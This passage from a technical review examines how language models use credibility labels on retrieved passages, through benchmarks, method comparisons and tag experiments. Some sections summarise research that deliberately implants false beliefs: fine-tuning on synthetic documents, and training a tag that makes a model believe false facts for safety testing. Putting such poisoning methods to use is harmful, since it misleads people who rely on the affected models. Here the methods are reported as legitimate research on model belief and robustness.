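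Even Llama2-13B can benefit from credibility scores without fine-tuning if the system uses them to adjust the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier word contributes to what the model writes next. Deng and colleagues first find the attention heads, the parts of the model that apply these weights, that contribute most to wrong answers in a small sample. In those heads, they multiply the weights on each passage by its rescaled credibility score, so a passage with the lowest score gets no attention there. This raised Llama2-13B from 12.5% to 33.6% on Natural Questions. With one, two or three false passages, the adjusted model also outperformed CAG-13B on F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. F1 also penalises long answers, so CAG-13B's format may again explain some of the gap.

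A system without correct labels could estimate credibility from agreement between passages. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this and showed untrained models the results as low, medium or high. Mistral 7B's HotpotQA score rose from 43.0% to 50.0% and Mistral Nemo's from 45.6% to 56.4%, while Gemma 7B's fell from 26.6% to 22.6%. These changes don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the method also runs each question several times with different labels and keeps the answer that agrees most with the others. The method can also give the highest credibility to false passages if most passages are unreliable and resemble one another.

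### Real claims and real sources

Information about a real source is weaker evidence than a label identifying exactly which passage contains an invented falsehood. Ge and colleagues tested how much this information helps models that have not been fine-tuned to use it. Using CONFACT, their dataset of real claims, they gave Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral conflicting passages about a claim, along with background on the sources from Media Bias/Fact Check.

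Accuracy is misleading here because the right answer is usually "no". This was so for 236 of the 287 claims on which human annotators confirmed a conflict, so a system that always says "no" is right 82% of the time. Taking a majority vote over the passages did barely better, with 83% accuracy for all three models. Ge and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" claims, so a system can't score well by always saying "no". Majority voting had a macro-F1 of only 49.1.

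| Method | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no background | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Direct answer with background | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Reasoning first, no background | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning first with background | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Instruction to filter passages, no background | 57.9 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Instruction to filter passages, with background | 58.3 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
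| Unreliable sources removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Passages reranked by relevance and credibility | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |

Background information helped all three models when they answered directly or reasoned first, but always by less than 5 points. When the models were prompted to filter out bad passages, background information barely helped Llama-3.1 and lowered the scores of Qwen-2 and Mistral. Removing unreliable sources made little difference, and reranking made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that the most credible source may not contain the evidence that settles a claim, and that reducing a description of a source to a single score loses information. They also had four language-technology researchers judge a sample of 20 claims. The researchers often answered "unsure", and background information raised their accuracy only from 49.5% to 50.3%.

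None of the models had trained on such backgrounds, so CONFACT doesn't measure what training could add. But if people gain so little from the same information, no training method can be expected to get much from it.

### Do current models need the training?

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (*What Counts as Evidence?*, 2026) tested 13 models, including several recent ones, on made-up situations in which two sources disagreed. The prompt gave each source's track record, meaning how often later checks had confirmed its earlier reports. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else. A model that relies entirely on track record should switch sides every time, a change of 100 percentage points, while a model that ignores it should show no change. In a separate request, they asked the models which source had the better record.

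| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

Almost all the larger models interpreted the track records correctly, but they differed greatly in how far they acted on them. GPT-6 Sol doesn't need training to prefer the better source in this setting. Qwen3.8-27B might need it, although an instruction could be enough. When Zhang and colleagues added a rule for weighing evidence to the prompts of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the effect of the swap grew by 39 and 47 points. The rule had no comparable effect on a 9-billion-parameter model, so smaller models may have more to gain from fine-tuning.

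The same gap between judging a source and acting on the judgment appears when models have to supply the label themselves. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. How much the models revised their answers had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (0.06 or less for every model, on a scale where 1 is perfect). When the models were asked to rate the site first, their ratings correlated 0.41 with an index built from existing reliability ratings, and their revisions correlated 0.46 with their own ratings. The models were thus moderately good at rating the sites but only partly followed their own ratings.

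Choosing the better of two sources is also easier than giving a source the right amount of weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen and Gemma models four-option questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than blind guessing, so its hint should change nothing. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the suggested option. Both models moved towards the suggested option in both cases. They did move away from an option when told in the hint that it was wrong, so the difficulty was in inferring this from the accuracy figure. In a related test, an explicit warning not to trust a quoted excerpt reduced the excerpt's influence but did not eliminate it.

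Larger models have a subtler problem. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tests how models combine a few worked examples of a task with a description that may or may not be relevant. GPT-6 Sol benefited much less from the description when it answered without reasoning first. When the prompt gave the description's reliability as 50%, 89% of GPT-6 Sol's replies and 80% of Opus 4.6's were close to a fixed-weight average. For every model, at most 24% of replies were close to the study's reference prediction.

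A model that gives a fixed weight to a source that is right half the time will partly rely on it every time, whether or not it is right. It would be better for the model to check the description against the examples, then rely on the description heavily or hardly at all. To teach this by fine-tuning, a training set would need low-credibility passages that are sometimes right, with enough other evidence in the prompt to tell when they are.

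## Does label training carry over to new domains and new kinds of flaw?

The CAG models learned from labels that measured how well a passage matched the question. An old or false passage can match a question perfectly, so the same training might not help against those flaws. Pan and colleagues tested this with two sets of news questions. The training carried over well to outdated news. On fake news, the scores depended heavily on the base model, and the two LLaMA-2 versions did much worse than the Mistral one.

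### Labels for old and fake news

The outdated-news set, EvolvingTempQA, has 321 questions whose answers change over time. For each question, Pan and colleagues ran a Google search and chose three relevant articles and four distractors, which are either off topic or out of date. Every article shows its publication date.

One question asks which food product recently had more than 30,000 pounds recalled. The reference answer is Tyson Foods, whose recall of chicken nuggets was in the news on 6 November 2023. The prompt also includes a similar recall by Perdue Foods from June 2019. The paper gives the question's date as 2011/10/23, presumably a mistake for 10 November 2023.

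The labels come from the test rule described earlier. A passage starts at its relevance level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and loses one level for each full period *h* that passes, where *h* is how long news on the topic stays current. Its level never drops below 1 and can't exceed the reliability of its source, which is rated on the same scale.

Suppose both recall stories have a relevance of 3 and come from reliable outlets, and *h* is one month. The Tyson story is four days old, so it loses no levels and stays at 3, or "high". The Perdue story is 53 months old, so it drops to 1, or "low". Both labels match those in the paper. Even with the longest available *h*, six months, the Perdue story would lose eight levels and still be low. The rule is steep, since a fully relevant story drops to medium once it is *h* old and to low at twice that age.

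The fake-news set, NewsPollutedQA, has 480 multiple-choice questions with four options each, based on news quizzes from July 2023 onwards. Each question comes with one real report. GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote fake reports, some as news articles and some as tweets, to support a randomly chosen wrong option. A fake has a source reliability of 1, so its label is always "low", however well it matches the question. Noise ratios of 50%, 67% and 75% mean one, two and three fakes for each real report.

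The rule gives each new flaw one of the three labels used in training, so the models never have to recognise an old or fake article themselves. The test is whether "low" still reduces a passage's influence when the passage is on topic. News also wasn't an entirely new domain, because the training data included 2,135 examples from NewsQA.

### Outdated news

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each noise ratio. The control is again LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on the same material without labels, and "sorted" means the most relevant passages came first.

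| Model | Prompt | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labels | 77.3 | 75.7 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sorted, no labels | 82.6 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Control | Labels | 68.5 | 65.7 | 58.9 |
| Control | Sorted, no labels | 77.9 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| CAG-7B | Labels | 85.0 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| CAG-13B | Labels | 86.0 | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| CAG-Mistral-7B | Labels | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.5 |

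CAG-7B lost 2.4 points as the noise ratio doubled, while ChatGPT lost 10. At 80% noise, CAG-7B beat the sorted control by 10.6 points and the control with labels by 23.7. All three CAG models had similar accuracy and stability, so the result doesn't depend on one base model.

CAG-Mistral-7B's advantage is mostly in prompts with a lot of noise, but at 40% noise it scored less than a point above an ordinary Mistral-7B-Instruct given sorted passages.

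Simpler methods also come close at 80% noise. When Pan and colleagues deleted the passages labelled low-credibility, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 80.0% and Vicuna-7B 79.1%, compared with 82.6% for CAG-7B. ChatGPT scored 80.6% with the prompt that asks for written reasoning about each document's credibility. With 321 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so these gaps could be due to chance.

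Deletion works well here because it loses little useful information. A four-year-old story, for example, is unlikely to help answer a question about the latest recall. Keeping weak passages makes more sense when low labels are often wrong or when the passages hold part of the answer. This test has few such cases if its labels are as clean as those in the recall example.

### Fake news

| Model | Prompt | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
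|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Labels | 25.4 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| Control | Labels | 48.1 | 47.7 | about 42 |
| ChatGPT | No labels | 34.0 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| ChatGPT | Labels | 60.4 | 58.8 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Labels | 51.5 | 40.2 | 31.5 |
| CAG-7B | Labels | 47.3 | 46.5 | 44.2 |
| CAG-13B | Labels | 52.9 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| CAG-Mistral-7B | Labels | 67.9 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

CAG-7B scored well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, but it was wrong more than half the time on a test where every fake carries a "low" label. ChatGPT, which was not fine-tuned to use the labels, beat it by more than 12 points at the two lower ratios of fake passages when given the same labels. CAG-7B was ahead only when three quarters of the passages were fake, though ChatGPT scored 45.0% at that ratio with the reasoning prompt.

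Pan and colleagues introduced credibility training because ChatGPT seemed to have limited sensitivity to labels, but on this test labels raised ChatGPT's score by 26 points with one fake report per question and by 34 with two. ChatGPT apparently used labels much better when they separated real reports from fakes than when they ranked many passages by relevance.

The control's results are a bigger problem for the claim that label training helped. The control was trained without credibility labels, yet it scored about one point higher than CAG-7B at the two lower ratios, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models scored more than 20 points above the original LLaMA-2-7B, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on question answering produced nearly all of the gain.

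CAG-7B loses only 3.1 points between the lowest and highest ratios of fakes, less than most models. This would be better evidence of discounting if its score were higher. LLaMA-2-7B loses only 4.1 points because it is guessing even at the lowest ratio.

CAG-Mistral-7B gave the method its best result. It did best at every ratio, and its lead over Mistral-7B-Instruct with labels grew from 16 points to 30 as the number of fakes increased. Its own score still fell by 6.6 points, although the real report was always present and a model that fully ignored low-labelled passages should have lost nothing. Pan and colleagues also didn't train a Mistral control without labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of fine-tuning in general. The LLaMA results show that the missing control could matter a great deal.

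### Problems with the fake-news scores

Some of these scores probably measure something other than resistance to fake news. When Pan and colleagues deleted the low-labelled passages, no fakes were left in the prompt, but ChatGPT still scored only 29.1% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 17.3%, which is below chance. The control scored 40.8%. With no fakes to mislead them, the untrained models must have been failing for another reason.

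One possible explanation is the answer format. The scoring checks whether the model's output contains the reference answer as an exact string, which is "C)Mike Pence" in the paper's printed example. A model that wrote only "Mike Pence" or "C" might have got no credit. If so, any fine-tuning that taught a model the expected format would raise its score, with or without labels.

The deletion may also have removed some real reports. Under the rule, a report that matches the question poorly starts with a low label and keeps it, even if its source is reliable. The fakes may well match better, because a model wrote them around the question and a wrong option.

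The Pence example shows how this could happen. The question is which Republican dropped out of the 2024 presidential race last weekend. The real report refers to "the former vice president" and, in the text shown, never names Pence. It got a high label, but a model also needs background knowledge to get the answer from it. Two of the three fakes report that Nikki Haley dropped out. The third dismisses that rumour and describes her as still in the race, so it contradicts the wrong answer it was meant to support.

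The paper's main and appendix tables also disagree. For LLaMA-2-70B without labels at 75% fake news, the main table gives 43.0% and the appendix gives 19.2%. With labels, both give 27.9%. So the labels either lowered the model's score by 15 points or raised it by 9, depending on which table is right. The appendix figure looks more plausible, because the same model scored only 27.7% without labels when half the passages were fake. Also at 75% fake news, the control with labels scores 38.3% in the main table and about 42% in the appendix, so CAG-7B's lead is either 6 points or about 2. On outdated news at 80% noise, LLaMA-2-70B with labels scores 53.6% in one table and 61.1% in the other.

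Pan and colleagues conclude that their approach "generalizes to scenarios previously unseen which require credibility". The outdated-news results support this, although CAG-7B also learned to write explanations and the control did not. The fake-news results support it only weakly. For LLaMA-2-7B, the only base model with a proper comparison, label training added nothing measurable at the two lower ratios and between 2 and 6 points at the highest.

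### Tests by other researchers

Deng and colleagues report that CrAM, which reweights a model's attention without fine-tuning it, outperforms supervised fine-tuning. They tested only one fine-tuned model, CAG-13B, so the result does not show that CrAM outperforms fine-tuning in general. They compared CAG-13B with CrAM on the same base model, LLaMA-2-13B, using 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each prompt had four Wikipedia passages and one to three generated falsehoods that all supported the same wrong answer.

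The credibility scores were always correct, either 10 or 1, as in the tests of untrained models. The prompt for CAG-13B closely follows the wording Pan and colleagues used in their tests, but the paper doesn't specify whether the passages carried the words "high" and "low" or the numbers 10 and 1. CAG-13B had trained only on words, so if it received numbers, the test also measured whether it could interpret an unfamiliar kind of label.

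The prompt also asked for an answer in "one or few words", but CAG-13B had learned to give an explanation first. Its exact-match scores were so low that Deng and colleagues used F1 instead in the main comparison, where CrAM won at every number of falsehoods. In an appendix, they counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, and CrAM still won "in most situations". They present both comparisons only as charts.

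The lenient measure should favour CAG-13B, perhaps too much. The generated falsehoods often deny the right answer by name, as in the Röntgen example, so a long answer that repeats such a denial would count as correct. CrAM's advantage on this measure is therefore better evidence than its advantage on F1.

However, CrAM had its own advantage because it was tuned to these questions and this style of falsehood, while CAG-13B was not. Deng and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset to choose which parts of the attention to adjust, and another 100 to decide how many. A fairer test of transfer would tune CrAM on one dataset and test both methods on another.

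With perfect labels, a system could also just delete the false passage, which is much simpler. LLaMA-2-13B scored 62.5% on TriviaQA with only the four real passages, compared with 59.9% for CrAM with a false passage added. On Natural Questions, CrAM scored higher, at 33.6% against 28.9%. The comparison with CAG-13B doesn't include deletion.

In a second outside test, Jiang and colleagues tested CAG-7B on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. Each prompt contained one false passage. They ran the test first with labels that were always correct, then with labels that a language model had estimated. The figures are percentages.

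| Question set | Exact match, correct labels | F1, correct labels | F1, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.8 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| 2WikiMHQA | 3.8 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| MuSiQue | 1.2 | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Untrained Llama3-8B with correct labels had an F1 of 63.0 on HotpotQA, about three times as high. It is a newer model, but answer length may explain more of the gap. If a model gives a correct two-word answer inside a 16-word sentence, precision is 12.5% and recall is 100%, which combine to an F1 of 22%. The same answer in a 40-word explanation gets less than 10%. CAG-7B's F1 scores could therefore reflect anything from mostly wrong answers to mostly right ones.

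Comparing the columns is more useful because the model stays the same. CAG-7B did better with correct labels than with estimated ones on all three sets. This suggests that it relies less on a false passage when the label is right, even though its training labels measured only relevance. The gains are small, at 1.6 to 3.6 points, but long answers shrink any difference on this scale.

The long answers are also a failure to carry over. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low exact-match scores partly to CAG-7B's difficulty in following instructions. Training on thousands of explanations taught the model to discuss its sources even when the user doesn't want it to. A developer could probably fix this by adding short answers to the training targets, each paired with an instruction to answer briefly.

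Estimated labels are the more realistic condition, because a system in actual use isn't told which passages are fake. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each passage from its own knowledge. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random Wikipedia passage above a random falsehood about 80% of the time. News is harder to rate, because a model can't check last week's events against what it learned in training. Adila and colleagues' method, which estimates credibility from agreement between passages, would also work poorly on NewsPollutedQA, because at the two higher ratios most passages are fakes, often with the same story.

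### Medicine and other specialist fields

Both outside tests use general-knowledge questions with passages from Wikipedia, so they don't show how a CAG model would do in medicine or law. Medical systems use similar labels, but with a different meaning. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) sorts medical knowledge into three tiers and gives the model written rules for each. The model must base its answers mainly on core knowledge and use extended knowledge as a supplement. It must mark exploratory knowledge as needing verification, and may use it only for reference when dealing with dosages, contraindications and adverse reactions. These rules are in the prompt, and the model isn't specifically trained on the tiers.

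*Med-R³* (2025) trains a medical model by reinforcement learning and ranks evidence on a six-level scale, with systematic reviews and meta-analyses at the top, randomised trials next, and expert opinion at the bottom. The levels depend on the type of study, so a case report can rank near the bottom even if it is completely accurate about its one patient.

A model that learned from relevance labels that "low" usually means "off topic" could seriously mishandle evidence that is weak but relevant. If the only evidence of a rare side effect is a case report, the model should mention the side effect and make clear how weak the evidence is. It shouldn't omit the side effect or present it as established. The tests of CAG models can't detect this kind of error because they check only whether the right answer appears, not how confidently the model states it.

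## Can a model learn from data alone what a reliability tag means?

The words "low credibility" mean something to a language model before credibility training, because they appear in ordinary text. So when a CAG model discounts a passage with that label, we can't tell how much of the label's meaning it learned from the training examples. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using random strings as tags. Their model learned which tag marked reliable statements, and then absorbed new statements with that tag more readily. The effect is small, though, and applies to text the model trains on rather than passages in its prompt.

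### Two tags and two stages

A model has absorbed a statement if it treats the statement as true when it answers related questions. For example, a model that had absorbed "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist who wants to see the tower to go to Rome.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by replacing the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that the model couldn't already know the statements. Each "definition" consists of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is the tag and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra. The examples in the table are modeled on the paper's, but the string for the second tag is invented.

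| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | plomvk abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | plomvk qwe Curie |
| Stage 2, question and answer | None | None |
| Test after stage 2 | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In stage 1, the answers about xyz all fit Cleopatra, so learning that xyz means Cleopatra helps the model predict them. Learning that abc means Socrates doesn't help, because the answers about abc never fit him. Definitions and questions are separate training examples, so the model has to connect them across documents.

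In stage 2, the model trains only to predict the text of definitions for new aliases. It then answers questions about them, and "scientist" counts as correct for both bgn and qwe. This training doesn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the training loss is almost identical for the two tags. If the model still does better on bgn than on qwe, stage 1 must have changed how it learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn without an algorithm designed to teach it that.

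### How large the effect is

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. Each tag covered 1,000 people in stage 1 and 320 new people in stage 2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings, so the result doesn't depend on one particular string.

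The model scored higher on exact match for new aliases with the reliable tag. The paper describes the differences as small but significant. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model scored lower overall, but the gap between the tags was wider.

Direct questions can also overstate how much a model will use what it has learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents with no tag or warning. The models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In a card game where the right choice depended on the same facts, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with matched truthful training.

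Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct name question, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, a result they say they are unsure how to explain. It doesn't fit the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. So the gap between the two familiar tags may come mostly from stage 1 lowering trust in the unreliable tag, rather than raising trust in the reliable one. When they trained on both stages' data together, however, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

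### What it depends on

The tag's accuracy matters most for discounting. In the main experiment, each tag predicted perfectly whether a definition was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made some of the definitions tagged reliable false and the same share of those tagged unreliable true. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the model ignored the tags. As the tags became more predictive, the model treated the two sets of definitions more differently.

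At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. It did so even though each person in stage 1 also had five training questions whose answers contradicted the false definition or supported the true one. A model that learns this way from a mostly accurate source may also absorb that source's rare errors, even when other training data contradicts them.

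The effect also depended on word order. It was clear only when the person's name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the tag came last, the effect vanished on the direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since a tag at the end can't affect how it processes the words before it. Orders with the alias after the name failed for a different reason. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a model that saw the name before the alias struggles to recall the name from the alias.

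The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Small models may not know enough, since the setup relies on the model knowing, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The effect also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is much weaker. The main text describes it as a replication, but the appendix calls the results unclear and reports no apparent effect in one of the tests.

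The effect weakened as the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) increased. It effectively disappeared when nearly all the data went into one batch, but the model's accuracy also fell.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch on a number puzzle with the same structure and found a weak effect. With more training questions per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy, and the definitions stopped making any difference. A model seems to learn from the tags, as from the credibility labels in Pan's data, only if it needs them to predict the answers.

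### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation is gradient alignment. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise the loss on an example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*₁ be the gradient for a definition, *g*₂ the gradient for a question about the same alias, and *η* the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, one small step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about:

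−*η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question. This would explain how the model can memorise the text of both kinds of definition equally well but use one kind more when answering questions.

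Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients on the stage 2 data before the model had trained on it, and found that the gradients of definitions and their questions were better aligned for the reliable tag. Theory also suggests that training in small batches favours weights where gradients from different examples are aligned. This fits the batch-size result, although the general fall in accuracy makes that result hard to interpret. But the gradients almost have to be aligned if learning a definition improves the answers, so the measurement describes how the effect works more than it explains why stage 1 produces it.

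The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable kind when it answers. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to identify each alias's tag. The probe failed for definitions in the standard order, even though the effect occurred with that order. In a summary on the project's website, they conclude that the selective retrieval hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated.

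Learning that one tag means "is" and the other "is not" may not fully explain the model's behavior, because even a tag with a familiar meaning doesn't guarantee that a model will learn accordingly. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used those words as tags, without stage 1, the model absorbed the "is" statements better when the test asked for the name, but not when it asked about attributes such as the person's country.

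### The same tags in a prompt

Implicit meta-learning is about training text, which changes a model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the weights stay fixed while the model reads the passages, so the main result doesn't show that a model will discount a tagged passage in its prompt.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to that problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before its question, in both training and testing. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never seen. So a model can learn from data alone what a meaningless tag implies about text in its prompt, as label training requires.

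But the task was much easier than a real search. Each prompt contained at most one definition, so the model never had to choose between sources. Definitions tagged as unreliable were also always wrong, so the task did not require the model to learn partial trust.

### How a source earns trust

In Krasheninnikov's experiments, answers to questions showed which tag was reliable. Ordinary training text rarely comes with such a check, but sources can still differ in how often they agree with the rest of the text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns from such differences. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of invented people, some of which began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper.

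Two groups of newspapers gave conflicting details about each person. For some people, further biographies with no named source supported one version or the other. For the rest, there was only one biography from each group and nothing else to support either version. The test used only the second set of people, so the model couldn't decide by counting repetitions of a claim and had to rely on the newspapers' track records on other people.

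The model had almost no preference when the extra biographies supported both groups equally, but when they favoured one group nine to one, it preferred that group's details about the other people too. It even learned to separate issues of one newspaper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

The same process could explain why models prefer some styles of writing. With no supporting biographies, LLaMA-2-7B favoured details written in newspaper style over those written in novel style 63.9% of the time. This preference disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when the novel style had nine times as much support as the newspaper style. Style may matter so much because, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, models usually train on web text without information about its source.

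Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn, though, that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could make an unreliable source look consistent with the rest of the data.

### When warnings have little effect

These experiments suggest that a claim from a respected institution should be easier to teach than the same claim with no named source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found no strong effect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. One version of the documents named well-known people and institutions, another named fictional ones, and a third named none. The model believed the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

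In another version, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A longer notice that listed the false parts did no better. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false.

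This doesn't directly contradict the results with random tags. In stage 1, Pythia was trained on thousands of examples where a tag predicted which definitions would be useless. Llama had no comparable training on the warnings, and its synthetic documents all supported the same claim. With 40,000 documents, a small effect of the source could also disappear. A closer comparison would first train a model on documents whose warnings correctly predict conflict with other text, then add new documents with the same warnings.

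One change that did work was putting the false claims in chats with an instruction to pretend that they were true. When Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer believed the claims. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only reduced belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats trained a separate role-playing behaviour without changing the model's normal answers.

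### Training a tag to mean "true"

Training can also teach a model to believe tagged text in the prompt rather than discount it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model for safety tests that would believe anything inside a "facts" tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tagged fact and written as if that fact were true. Most of the facts were false, but the researchers included some true ones so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

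They then gave the model new false facts and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Part of the increase probably reflects a change in how the model presents its answers. The original model sometimes went along with a tagged fact but nearly always mentioned where the fact came from, which counted as a failure.

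When a user challenged its answer, the model also gave up the false fact more often than models trained on documents about that one fact. Still, it applied what it had learned about the tag to facts it had never seen, and it did so more often when training covered more facts. A developer who wants a tag to signal doubt may likewise need training documents that cover many different claims, not just many documents about a few.

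## Can a model learn to spot false passages that carry no label?

Search results usually come without credibility labels. But a developer who makes false passages for training knows which ones are false, and can use that knowledge to train a model without putting labels in its prompts. The model then has to judge each passage from its text and its own memory. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a small classifier this way. It rarely flagged a genuine passage, but it missed about a third of the false ones, and it needed training on each kind of falsehood to handle them all.

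### A classifier inside the question-answering model

Hong and colleagues started with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a question-answering model with 220 million parameters. Its encoder reads the question with each passage separately and turns each pair into a set of numbers. Its decoder uses all the sets together to write the answer. The researchers added a single-layer classifier that takes the encoder's output for one passage and estimates the probability that the passage is altered.

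The training passages come from Natural Questions. A program finds the correct answer in a passage and replaces it with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. The program records which passages it changed, so nobody has to label them by hand.

The classifier and the question-answering model train together on the sum of three losses. One of them, the answer loss, is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss and keeps the model trained on its main task.

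The classification loss, called binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong verdicts on individual passages. With *M* passages, it is:

−(1/*M*) Σ [ *t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*) ]

Here *p* is the classifier's probability that a passage is altered, and *t* is 1 if it is altered and 0 if it isn't.

The contrastive loss compares the passages for one question with each other:

−log [ Σ exp(*p*) over altered passages / Σ exp(*p*) over all passages ]

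Suppose two of five passages are altered. The classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being altered, and gives each genuine passage 0.1. The classification loss is 0.41, and nearly 80% of it comes from the altered passage that got 0.2. The contrastive loss is 0.64, compared with 0.92 if all five passages had the same probability.

Hong and colleagues added the contrastive loss because most passages are genuine, so a classifier can do fairly well by labeling every passage genuine. If 15% of passages are altered, it will be right 85% of the time. But this strategy doesn't reduce the contrastive loss, which falls only when altered passages get higher probabilities than genuine ones.

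Without the classifier, FiD averaged 38.2% exact match across three levels of altered passages. The average rose to 43.0% with the classification loss alone, 42.6% with the contrastive loss alone, and 44.3% with both. Each level used the same 256 questions and each version had one training run, so the small advantage of using both could be due to chance.

The classifier affects FiD's answer only through training, which pushes the encoder to record signs of alteration in the numbers it passes to the decoder. The decoder never receives the classifier's output. The 2024 paper *Truth-Aware Context Selection* describes a system that uses classifiers more directly. It has one classifier for each layer of a language model, trained on the model's internal representations of true and untrue information, and it uses the classifiers' results to mask untruthful text from the model's attention.

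### Giving the verdicts to GPT-3.5

Hong and colleagues also used the FiD classifier to help GPT-3.5, a much larger model that they didn't fine-tune. After the passages and the question, they added a line listing the passages the classifier had flagged and stating that the answer would be based on the others. This line is again a credibility label in the prompt, but a trained classifier estimated it from the text.

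For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,830 test questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. The columns give the approximate share of passages with a swapped name.

| Model | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD trained with the classifier | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
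| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, finding altered passages itself | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with the classifier's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

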